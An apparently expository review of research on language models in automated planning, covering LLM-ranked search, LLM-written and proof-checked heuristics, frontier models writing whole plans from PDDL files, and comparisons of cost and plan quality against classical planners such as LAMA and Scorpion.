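A better model therefore reduced the search considerably. The model also completed each trial plan from the point the search had reached, so the reduction may not come only from better probabilities in the selection formula. The tests do not include a uniform prior, which gives every permitted token the same probability. Llama 1B solved none of these problems by writing the most probable plan, so its probabilities could guide the search worse than a uniform prior would.

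The household experiments do not test a uniform prior either, or run an ordinary planner on the same starting states, so they do not isolate the language model's contribution to planning. Only four failures came from the search, all with the smallest model, so ranking quality seems to have limited success very little. Even the 4B model may rank actions well enough, or the heuristic may make up for poor rankings.

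In the dishwasher example, the model's preferences don't change the number of rounds. With `open` and `walk` both at 0.5, the search tries each of them once, and the heuristic still sends it back to `open` in the third round. The wineglass problem is also small enough for a program to go through every state without guidance. There are at most 30 states if the agent can be near one of four things or none, the glass can be on the table, in the hand or in the dishwasher, and the door can be open or closed. A good ranking may matter more in ALFWorld, where the longest plan has 30 actions.

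The heuristic might be even stronger than it looks, because the paper lists "remaining plan cost" as a component alongside FF and LM-cut without defining it. If this is the cost of a plan that Fast Downward finds from the state being evaluated, the planner has already solved the problem that the language model is supposed to help with.

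## Having the language model write the heuristic once, as code

A classical planner with a complete PDDL model can find a plan without a language model. It has its own heuristics, which can score a state with a tiny fraction of the computation a language model call requires. This is the main objection to having a language model rank actions at every state. SimPlan's experiments did not address this objection because they did not include classical planners.

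### How much search a model call must save

Suppose a heuristic written as ordinary code scores 10,000 states a second and a language model answers 10 calls a second. A search that calls the model for every state is then as fast as one that uses the coded heuristic only if it finds a plan after examining a thousandth as many states.

Even if the language model ranks actions perfectly, the planner must call it once for each action in the plan. For a plan of 50 actions, the calls take at least five seconds, in which the coded heuristic can score 50,000 states. If the classical search finds a plan after scoring fewer states than that, it is faster than any search that uses the model's rankings.

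Scoring a thousand times fewer states is less remarkable on problems that need a lot of search, because a small advantage at each step multiplies. If the classical search scores twice as many states for each additional action in the plan, it scores about a million for a 20-action plan, which takes 105 seconds. The model-guided search takes equally long if the number of states it scores grows by a factor of 1.42 per action instead of 2.

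These figures assume that each model call scores one state. An action ranking covers all *b* applicable actions of a state in a single call, while a heuristic normally scores their *b* successors one by one. The ranking then has to reduce expansions only by a factor of 1,000/*b*, which is 100 with ten applicable actions and 5 with 200. Model guidance therefore looks better when very many actions are applicable, though LAMA saves the same work by computing a state's estimate only when it expands that state, and a model takes longer to process 200 actions.

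The objection is also weaker when the world model is slow. If a robot's planner needs a second to check each movement, expanding a state with ten possible movements takes ten seconds. A language model call that takes a tenth of a second adds only 1% to that time, and a good ranking could let the planner skip nine of the ten checks.

Finally, some goals depend on everyday knowledge that no PDDL file contains, such as which action would make sense for a character in a story, and a relaxed plan cannot supply it. If the knowledge is needed only to interpret the goal, one call to a language model before the search may be enough. For example, the model can determine which groceries belong in the fridge and write the answer as goal facts.

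A planner may also need only one round of calls to a language model to get knowledge about how to solve a kind of problem. The model writes a heuristic as a program, and the planner runs the program in every state without calling the model again.

### The best of 25 programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, applied this idea to PDDL planning. Their prompt contains the domain file, a small and a large training problem, some of the planner's code, and example heuristics for two other domains. The method has three steps:

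1. The model writes 25 heuristic functions in Python, each in a separate call.
2. Each function guides greedy best-first search on a set of training problems.
3. The function that solves the most training problems becomes the heuristic for every later problem in the domain.

The test used 720 problems from eight domains of the 2023 planning competition. Some of these problems need plans with hundreds of steps. DeepSeek R1 wrote the heuristics, which ran in Pyperplan, the simple Python planner that Silver and colleagues had used.

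| Heuristic | Planner written in | Solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |
| Best heuristic from conventional machine learning | C++ | 371 |
| FF | C++ | 295 |
| FF | Python | 243 |

The two Python rows give the fairest comparison, because only the heuristic differs. The C++ planners are much faster, which puts the generated heuristics at a disadvantage. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* reports that in some domains the generated heuristics led to fewer expansions than the other heuristics, so their success did not come only from being quick to compute. The conference slides by Corrêa and colleagues list 174 problems solved by DeepSeek R1 without the method, apparently by writing whole plans. If so, search with the model's heuristics solved more than twice as many problems as the model did by writing plans.

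*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) repeated the method with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all ten domains of the same competition track and got better results. The heuristics solved 573 of 900 problems, compared with 298 for FF in the same planner. Without Ferry and Satellite, which Pyperplan can read only after conversion, the totals are 449 of 720 for the heuristics and 218 for FF. FF's total on those eight domains was higher in the first test, so easier conditions do not explain the newer model's improvement.

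### Repairing a heuristic with counterexamples

A count of solved problems gives the model little information about what is wrong with a program, so Pereira and colleagues developed a second method that returns the exact state in which a heuristic fails. One of their Blocksworld examples also shows what a generated heuristic computes.

Block b1 is on b2, b3 is on b4, and b1 and b3 have to swap places. Gemini's first heuristic counts two actions for each misplaced block, subtracts one if the arm is holding a block, and adds two for each deadlock it detects. At the start, two blocks are misplaced and it detects no deadlock, so the estimate is 4. If the arm picks up b3, the heuristic detects a deadlock because b1 covers the place where b3 has to go. It subtracts one for the held block and adds two for the deadlock, so the estimate rises to 5.

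| State | First heuristic | Repaired heuristic | Actions really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Arm holds b3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Arm holds b1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The only applicable actions are picking up b1 and picking up b3, and the first heuristic scores both resulting states as worse than the current one. When given this counterexample, the model rewrote the program to look for cycles of blocks that obstruct each other. The new version detects the deadlock at the start and adds the penalty there.

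The method repeats this repair until the heuristic is "direct" on the training problems. A heuristic is direct if every state the search can reach by improving moves alone has at least one successor with a better estimate. Hill climbing, which always moves to a better successor and keeps no queue, then cannot get stuck. In effect, the heuristic ranks actions and always puts a useful one first.

| Domain (90 problems each) | FF, best-first search | Best of 25, best-first search | Repaired, hill climbing |
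|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 23 | 84 | 77.3 |
| Childsnack | 12 | 58 | 71.7 |
| Ferry | 45 | 67 | 72.3 |
| Floortile | 11 | 30 | 40.7 |
| Miconic | 61 | 83 | 90.0 |
| Rovers | 29 | 44 | 42.7 |
| Satellite | 35 | 57 | 55.7 |
| Sokoban | 29 | 30 | 30.0 |
| Spanner | 30 | 66 | 75.0 |
| Transport | 23 | 54 | 68.0 |
| Total | 298 | 573 | 623.3 |

The last column averages three runs. The repair method needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain, compared with 25 for the original method, and testing them took about 11 minutes instead of 206 processor-hours. Hill climbing got stuck once in 2,700 attempts at test problems, and every other failed attempt ran out of time. The model had seen only much smaller problems, so the programs must capture something general about these domains.

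### Numbers, game rules and hierarchies

Some problems are hard to write in PDDL. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2026) replace the PDDL files with two handwritten Rust functions, one that lists a state's successors and one that checks whether a state meets the goal. A language model reads both functions and writes a heuristic.

This format can describe a version of Pacman in which the ghosts follow fixed rules. It can also describe Twin Prime, in which the planner combines numbers by arithmetic until it produces a large enough twin prime. With GPT-4.1's heuristics, greedy best-first search solved 16 of 20 Pacman problems and 18 of 20 Twin Prime problems. With a simple heuristic that adds up the distances to each goal condition, it solved 14 Pacman problems and all 20 Twin Prime problems, so the language model gave no clear advantage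 here.

On 360 numeric problems from the 2023 competition, GPT-4.1's first working heuristic solved 207, while the best single classical heuristic solved 217. Letting the planner try up to ten GPT-4.1 heuristics in turn raised the total to 247. A combination of six classical heuristics solved 295, although the six had been selected based on their results on the same problems.

The time it takes to score a state also matters among coded heuristics. In a domain about buying goods at several markets, about half the heuristics written by Anthropic's models used elaborate route-finding. Searches using these heuristics ran out of time after a few thousand expansions on medium-sized problems, while searches using a crude distance estimate solved 16 of 20.

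*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) extended the best-of-many method to hierarchical planning. A hierarchical problem starts with a large task, such as delivering a crate, and methods in the domain file split it into smaller tasks until only actions remain. The heuristic has to read the state and estimate the work left in the pending tasks.

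With a language model and search algorithm fixed in advance for each domain, the generated heuristics solved 143 of 180 problems, compared with 132 and 130 for two classical heuristics in the same planner. A problem counted as solved if any of the chosen model's programs solved it, so a user would have to run several programs. Choosing the best model for each problem after seeing the results raised the total to 155, compared with 153 for the strongest version of PANDA, a leading hierarchical planner.

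Nearly half of the 928 generated programs solved nothing, mostly because they did not fit the planner's interface. In Towers, the methods leave at most one option in any state, so no heuristic could have reduced the search.

### One heuristic for every domain

Each program described so far works in only one PDDL domain, unlike FF's heuristic, which works in any. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, used language models to write heuristics that work in any domain. Their system evolves C++ programs over 320 rounds. In each round a model rewrites an existing heuristic, and the planner tests the result on 100 training problems from ten domains. The system keeps an archive sorted by how well each heuristic guides the search and how fast it runs, so it does not compare slow, accurate programs directly with fast, rough ones.

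On 720 problems from other domains, with greedy best-first search throughout, the results were:

| Heuristic | Solved |
|---|---|
| Best evolved heuristic | 368 |
| Evolved version of FF with unchanged estimates | 352 |
| Sum of the costs of the goal facts (the strongest of 19 existing heuristics) | 352 |
| FF | 350 |
| Counting unfinished goals | 334 |
| No guidance | 116 |

The evolved version of FF computes exactly the same estimates faster, but solves only two more problems. The best evolved heuristic also computes a relaxed plan, but adds a penalty when several actions in it change the same part of the state. Such actions may interfere with one another, which a relaxed plan doesn't account for. Gestrin and Seipp picked this program from 18 runs based on its test results, so its lead of 16 problems is probably somewhat inflated.

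Goal counting is fast to compute and solved almost as many problems as FF. It nearly always failed by running out of memory, while FF mostly ran out of time. But speed is not enough on its own. A search with no guidance spends the least time on each state but solved only 116 problems.

### A Sokoban solver written by agents

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, generated heuristics solved only one more problem than FF, 30 versus 29. Healey (2026), a software developer, got better results by having AI agents write an entire Sokoban solver. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* describes a 14-day session with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 430 subagents, which would have cost about $3,500 at API prices.

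With ten minutes per level, the solver solved 10 more levels than Festival, the leading rival, on a collection of 3,272 levels, and 18 more on a collection of 10,043. It solved 24 levels that no program had solved before.

An obvious heuristic for Sokoban, counting the boxes already on goal squares, leads the search into traps because a box pushed onto its goal too early can permanently block the others. The solver therefore also needs pruning rules that detect unsolvable positions. A wrong rule can remove every solution, so Healey checked each new one against 2,632 known solutions and found two that would have pruned a correct path. A separate program, which the agents could not edit, replayed every finished solution move by move.

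Such checks can expose a bad rule, but they cannot prove that a rule is safe on levels nobody has solved.

### Proving that a heuristic never overestimates

Optimal planning depends on a guarantee of that kind. Suppose the best plan for a problem has six actions and another has seven. If the heuristic overestimates the remaining cost from a state on the best plan, so that the cost so far plus the estimate is 8, A* can reach the goal by the seven-action plan first and return it. A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible, and A* with an admissible heuristic always returns a cheapest plan if a plan exists.

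Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, published in October, have a language model write each heuristic together with a proof that it is admissible. The program and the proof are both in Lean, so the proof concerns the code that the planner runs. It is enough to prove two facts about the heuristic *h*:

- *h*(*s*) = 0 in every goal state *s*.
- *h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*s*′) whenever an action *a* with cost *c*(*a*) leads from *s* to *s*′.

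The second condition means that an action can lower the estimate by at most its own cost. Along any plan, the estimate therefore falls by at most the plan's total cost. Since the estimate ends at zero, it cannot have started above that total.

In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. The generated heuristic is

*h* = 2*W* + *R* + *F*

where *W* is the number of passengers still waiting, *R* the number riding, and *F* the number of floors where the lift still has to pick someone up or let someone out, not counting its current floor. A waiting passenger must board and leave, a riding passenger must only leave, and each move reaches at most one new floor. For one passenger going from floor 2 to floor 3, with the lift at floor 1, the estimate is exact throughout:

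| After | *W* | *R* | *F* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| moving to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| boarding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| moving to floor 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| leaving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate can also be too low. If two passengers on floors 1 and 2 want to swap floors and the lift is at floor 1, the formula gives 5, but the shortest plan has six actions. Like the relaxed plan in the ferry problem, the formula does not count the trip back.

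A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but gives the search no guidance. The coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore runs the planner on training problems and keeps revising the heuristic and its proof. A separate program rebuilds everything and rejects proofs that contain gaps or new axioms. It accepts a heuristic only if LeanPlan solves at least as many training problems as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expands fewer states on the problems both solve.

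The test covered the ten competition domains and three new ones that had never been public. Each planner had 300 seconds per problem.

| Domain (90 problems each) | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 11 | 20 |
| Ferry | 19 | 29 |
| Satellite | 27 | 25 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 17 | 14 |
| Cisterns (new) | 26 | 25 |
| Qubit Routing (new) | 7 | 22 |
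| All thirteen domains | 272 | 348 |

Without a useful heuristic, LeanPlan solved 162 problems and Scorpion 166, so the improvement comes from the generated heuristics rather than from a faster search. The results in the new domains are good evidence that the model did more than recall published heuristics.

More than half of LeanPlan's lead comes from the Spanner domain. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path, collects spanners that can each tighten only one nut, and tightens the nuts at the end. The problem becomes unsolvable if the worker leaves too many spanners behind. The heuristic discards a state if there are more loose nuts than usable spanners that the worker carries or can still reach. A relaxed plan doesn't detect this dead end because it can reuse the same spanner. Excluding Spanner, LeanPlan still solved 209 competition problems, compared with 191 for Scorpion.

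The time each evaluation takes matters here too. The classical heuristic LM-cut is also admissible, but it is so slow to compute that its searches took five times as long as LeanPlan's on the problems both solved.

LeanPlan took an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain to develop a heuristic and its proof, and the finished heuristic needs no further model calls. Tree of Interaction's depth-first version cost $0.23 per problem with GPT-4 Turbo, so $17.30 would have paid for about 75 problems.

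### What guidance fixed in advance cannot use

A program written for a whole domain can still compute facts about each new problem. LeanPlan's Sokoban heuristic works out the distances in each level before the search starts. But such a program cannot exploit a peculiarity that the model did not account for when writing it. For example, if all the ghosts in a Pacman level are trapped, a model given that level could leave out the danger calculation.

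Tuisov and colleagues tried showing GPT-4.1 the specific problem before it wrote the heuristic. In a domain about setting counters, where the answer is often obvious from the starting values, the number of problems solved rose from 4 to 14 out of 20. In Market Trader it fell from 20 to 3, and the total over the 360 numeric problems fell from 247 to 225. They suspect that GPT-4.1 was too weak to use the extra information. The approach also requires new heuristics for every problem.

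In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's method, the language model reads a description of each problem and suggests landmarks, which are then checked. The planner doesn't need to call the model at each state, and the resulting heuristic remains admissible. On eight competition domains, the share of problems solved was 7.5 percentage points higher than with FF and 3.1 points higher than with LAMA.

Most of these methods also need training problems, and weak training sets cause further errors. Meneguzzi and colleagues chose among programs by running them on the smallest problem in each domain, which eliminated broken programs but could not distinguish good ones from mediocre ones. LeanPlan's proofs hold only under assumptions about the domain, such as that at most one block is directly on top of another, and the planner checks these assumptions before it uses the heuristic. In Cisterns, three test problems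 violated an assumption that all 20 training problems had satisfied. LeanPlan rejected all three, and Scorpion solved one of them.

The method of Tuisov and colleagues needs no training problems because it tries each new heuristic directly on the problem at hand. GPT-4.1 took about 36 seconds and two cents to write one. That may suit a user with a single unusual problem, for whom 70 minutes of preparation would not be worthwhile. The method still depends on a readable description of the problem. The generated heuristics solved few problems in Pathways and Settlers, probably because it is hard to tell from the variable names in those domains what the variables mean.

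## Frontier models that plan without an external world model

Hybrid planners keep the world model outside the language model because the models of 2024 often lost track of the state. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested whether newer models still need an external world model. They gave each model the PDDL files of a problem and asked it to produce a complete plan without tools. In the May 2026 revision, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, the best model solved more problems than a leading classical planner.

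### 360 new problems

Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Some are very large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and 470 passengers in Miconic. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved problems from other domains, and a short checklist that included the requirement that every action be applicable. Each model had one attempt per problem, and the validator VAL checked the plan. LAMA had 30 minutes on one processor core and stopped at its first plan.

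Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, and GPT-5 solved 205. Of the two classical planners, Scorpion Maidu solved 234 and the older LAMA solved 204. GPT-4.1 solved only 20. It came out less than four months before GPT-5 but does not reason at length before answering.

A lead of 11 problems could be due to chance, and it also depends on the choice of domains. The first version of the study shows how much the domains differ:

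| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
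| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 beat LAMA in only two domains, Spanner and Childsnack, the second of which involves making sandwiches for children, some with allergies. In the other six domains, LAMA solved a total of 171 problems and GPT-5 solved 122. LAMA's relaxed plans miss the dead ends in Spanner, but a model can avoid them without search by picking up every spanner on the way to the nuts.

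LAMA and GPT-5 therefore complement each other. Taking the better result in each domain gives 254 solved problems, and GPT-5 also solved three Floortile problems that LAMA did not. Running both would solve at least 257, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved alone.

### Replacing the names with random strings

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, 14 fewer than before. GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93. Even these drops are small compared with that of GPT-4, which could solve hardly any Blocksworld problems once the names were misleading.

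Large changes within domains partly cancel out in the totals. With random names, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 14 problems in Miconic and 13 in Childsnack, but gained nine in Spanner and seven in Blocksworld. It also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised problems it solved, and the extra reasoning may have helped. Some of these changes may be chance, since each model had only one attempt.

However, the revised study found evidence that the models recognised some of the domains despite the random names. Renaming an action does not change its preconditions or effects, so a model can still recognise Blocksworld, one of the best-known planning domains, from an action that takes one object off another and fills the hand. It can then apply a method it already knows.

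The effect of renaming may also depend on how many tokens a model has to reason. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the predicates in small Blocksworld problems and limited the model's answers to 2,048 tokens. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model never refused, but it wrote more malformed and inapplicable actions. This is a problem for systems that send easy problems to a language model and hard ones to a planner, because a difficulty estimate computed from the PDDL structure stays the same when the names change and so cannot predict the drop.

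Success with PDDL files is also weak evidence of success at other kinds of planning. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on topological problems, such as enclosure. On its planning tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.2% and the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8%. GPT-6 Astra reached 82% on the easy level, where people solved almost everything.

### Why another study found so little planning ability

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) found nearly the opposite: language models ignored preconditions and missed the goal in most cases, and elaborate prompts and agent designs did little to help.

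The study tested four language models on 50 new problems in five domains, 40 of them solvable. The models saw an English description but not the PDDL model used to check their actions. GPT-4o had the best result for whole plans, solving 31 of the 40 solvable problems (78%) when prompted to think step by step. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

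| | Corrêa and colleagues | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | mostly reasoning models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite |
| Problem description | PDDL files, with two solved examples | English, with no solved examples |
| Plan length | up to 1,438 actions in LAMA's plans | 2 to 63 actions in the shortest plans |
| Limit on the answer | the provider's default | 4,096 tokens |
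| Task | write a whole plan | write a whole plan, or act step by step |

The difference in models explains most of the disagreement. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left out reasoning models because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for models without built-in reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues tested one such non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1, and it did badly too. The difficulty of the problems cannot explain the disagreement, since the problems in the October study were much smaller.

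Its lowest scores also come from a strict rule. When the models acted step by step, a single inapplicable action ended the attempt. GPT-4o, again the best model, solved only 40% of the solvable problems this way. In principle, acting should never be harder than writing a plan, because an agent can read the whole description in four calls, work out a plan, and then carry it out. The call limit allowed this, but the agents usually chose one action at a time and checked the current state before only 7% of their actions. Inapplicable actions caused 84% of the failures.

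The agents could ask for the current state, but not for a list of applicable actions. A planning tool that supplied this list would have prevented these failures, although the agents might then have failed in other ways. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a validator that blocks inapplicable actions before the agent carries them out.

### Giving an agent the simulator

In tests by Göbel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only three more Blocksworld problems with a simulator that listed the applicable actions than it did by writing whole plans. They contrast this with programming, where agents benefit greatly from running their code because a failed test shows that something is wrong and often where. The simulator gave no such signal about progress towards the goal.

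Seeing each state did not lead to shorter plans either. On the 49 problems that every method solved, the plans Haiku wrote in one go were usually no longer than those it built step by step. Both were mostly shorter than the plans of a LAMA configuration that keeps improving its first solution until time runs out. On the seven of these problems that fall between the 40th and 50th in the benchmark, plans averaged 78.0 actions when Haiku wrote them in one go, 78.6 when it built them step by step, and 92.6 for LAMA.

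Göbel and colleagues suspect that the model was recalling patterns from its training data, because it either found a short plan or found none. But a model that had learned a good general procedure for Blocksworld would produce the same results. Researchers would need to test less familiar domains to tell the two explanations apart.

Smaller models have more to gain from outside help. In *GAVEL* (2026), Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B completed 22% and 41% of a set of long tasks by writing one plan. When the system reported invalid plans to them, they reached 55% and 76%, using about three model calls per task. GAVEL adds a graph of the world to repair some errors without calling the model, such as those that follow directly from an action's preconditions and effects. It calls the model again only for the remaining errors.

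### Finding the shortest plan

The newest models can solve a planning problem reliably and still miss the shortest solution. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used 4-by-4 boards, some with up to three blocked cells, on which numbered tiles slide into the one empty space. The models were prompted for a shortest solution and responded in a single answer without tools. The main test had 320 boards whose shortest solutions take 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

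| Model | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 again solved all the harder boards, which need 50 or 60 moves. However, their solutions averaged 71, 80 and 99 moves more than necessary, making them two to three times as long as the shortest ones.

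These boards are unusually easy for a classical search. Cheng and Ling chose only boards whose shortest solution moves a tile closer to its goal position at every step, so the sum of the tiles' distances from their goal positions equals the number of moves needed. A* with this sum as its heuristic never expands a state reached by moving a tile away from its goal position, and it always returns a shortest solution.

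Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, describe Blocksworld problems on which the comparison favours the language model. Each problem has many towers, and the goal is to dig certain blocks out of them and build a new tower. In most of the tests, no two of these goal blocks are in the same tower, so the minimum number of actions is

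2 × (number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

because every covering block takes two actions to remove, and every goal block except the lowest takes two actions to stack. In one problem with 50 blocks, b3 has to go on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

Gemini 3 Pro found optimal plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA reached its limit at about 25, and A* with LM-cut, an optimal planner, solved none of the problems. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. The model still solved many of them, but it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks.

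However, the classical planners had only 60 seconds, and a short program could solve these problems without any search. The model was also less consistent than the paper suggests. The paper describes the successful plans as optimal, but it reports that in the test with growing numbers of goal blocks, 58% of the plans were valid and only 21% were optimal. When each tower contained two goal blocks, 58% were valid and only 10% were optimal, and the valid plans typically had costs 25% to 35% above the optimum.

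### Very long plans

Corrêa and colleagues report several valid plans with more than 500 actions, which would take an accuracy of about 99.9% per action if errors were independent. (Bohnet and colleagues credit the models in that study with plans of up to 1,194 steps, but this is the length of the longest plan that LAMA found in Blocksworld and Rovers.)

Longer plans also need more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, so a 22-action plan takes about 1,000 tokens and a 1,000-action plan about 47,000. Its failed attempts were often among the longest, which suggests it was reaching the limit on how much it could generate. Summaries of its reasoning show it listing the blocks above each goal block, then removing them one by one, much as a program would.

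A classical planner has no such limit on the length of a plan, but it can run out of time or memory during the search, so which system handles long plans better depends on the domain. In Miconic, where LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 actions, LAMA solved all 45 problems and GPT-5 solved 35. In Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld problems, the language model did much better than LAMA.

### Checking plans and recognising impossible problems

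Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 of 360 problems and failed on the other 115. Without a validator, a user would not know which plans to trust. The validator needs the same PDDL rules as a planner, so a formal world model is still necessary wherever an invalid plan would do harm. But the validator can apply that world model once, to the finished plan, instead of at every step of the search.

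A complete search can prove that a problem has no solution if the state space is small enough to exhaust, but a validator cannot. Ten problems in the October study were impossible, for example because a city had no truck or because the goal was a circular tower of blocks. The language models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those successes came from a single problem. They declared a solvable problem impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Göbel and colleagues' agent made that mistake on at least four of 102 problems. None of these results comes from a frontier reasoning model, so newer models may do better.

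### Paying for each plan or building a planner once

LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Their GPT-5 experiments cost about $100. If this covers both versions of the 360 problems, each attempt cost about 14 cents. That is little for a single problem, but it would add up for a company that plans thousands of deliveries a day.

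Katz and colleagues object that this effort is wasted, because the model starts over on each new problem. They argue that a language model should instead build a planner once, which people can then test, maintain and run with little compute. Besides heuristics and PDDL files, the model can write a policy, a program that chooses the actions for any problem in a domain. In one version, the model first writes its strategy as pseudocode, works through it on test problems to correct it, and then turns it into a program.

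Seipp, who co-wrote the frontier study, takes a similar view in the abstract of an invited talk at the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), part of ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. Seipp writes that frontier models outperform the strongest classical planners in several domains, but that using one as the planner is rarely the best choice.

For a few problems, however, asking the model directly is cheaper, since the $17.30 that LeanPlan costs per domain would pay for about 120 attempts by GPT-5. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that current methods need someone to decide which facts describe a state. That is hard for an agent that uses apps, for instance, because the agent may not know whether a payment is possible until the payment service replies.

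These results make it harder to justify calling a language model to rank actions at every state, because a frontier model can write the whole plan in one call and a validator can check it with very little compute. If the plan is wrong, the system can try again or give the problem to a classical planner. Step-by-step ranking would be worthwhile only if it solved problems that both the frontier model and the classical planner fail to solve, or if it used a model so small that all its calls together cost less than one call to a frontier model. None of these studies tested a frontier model as the ranker inside a planner's search.
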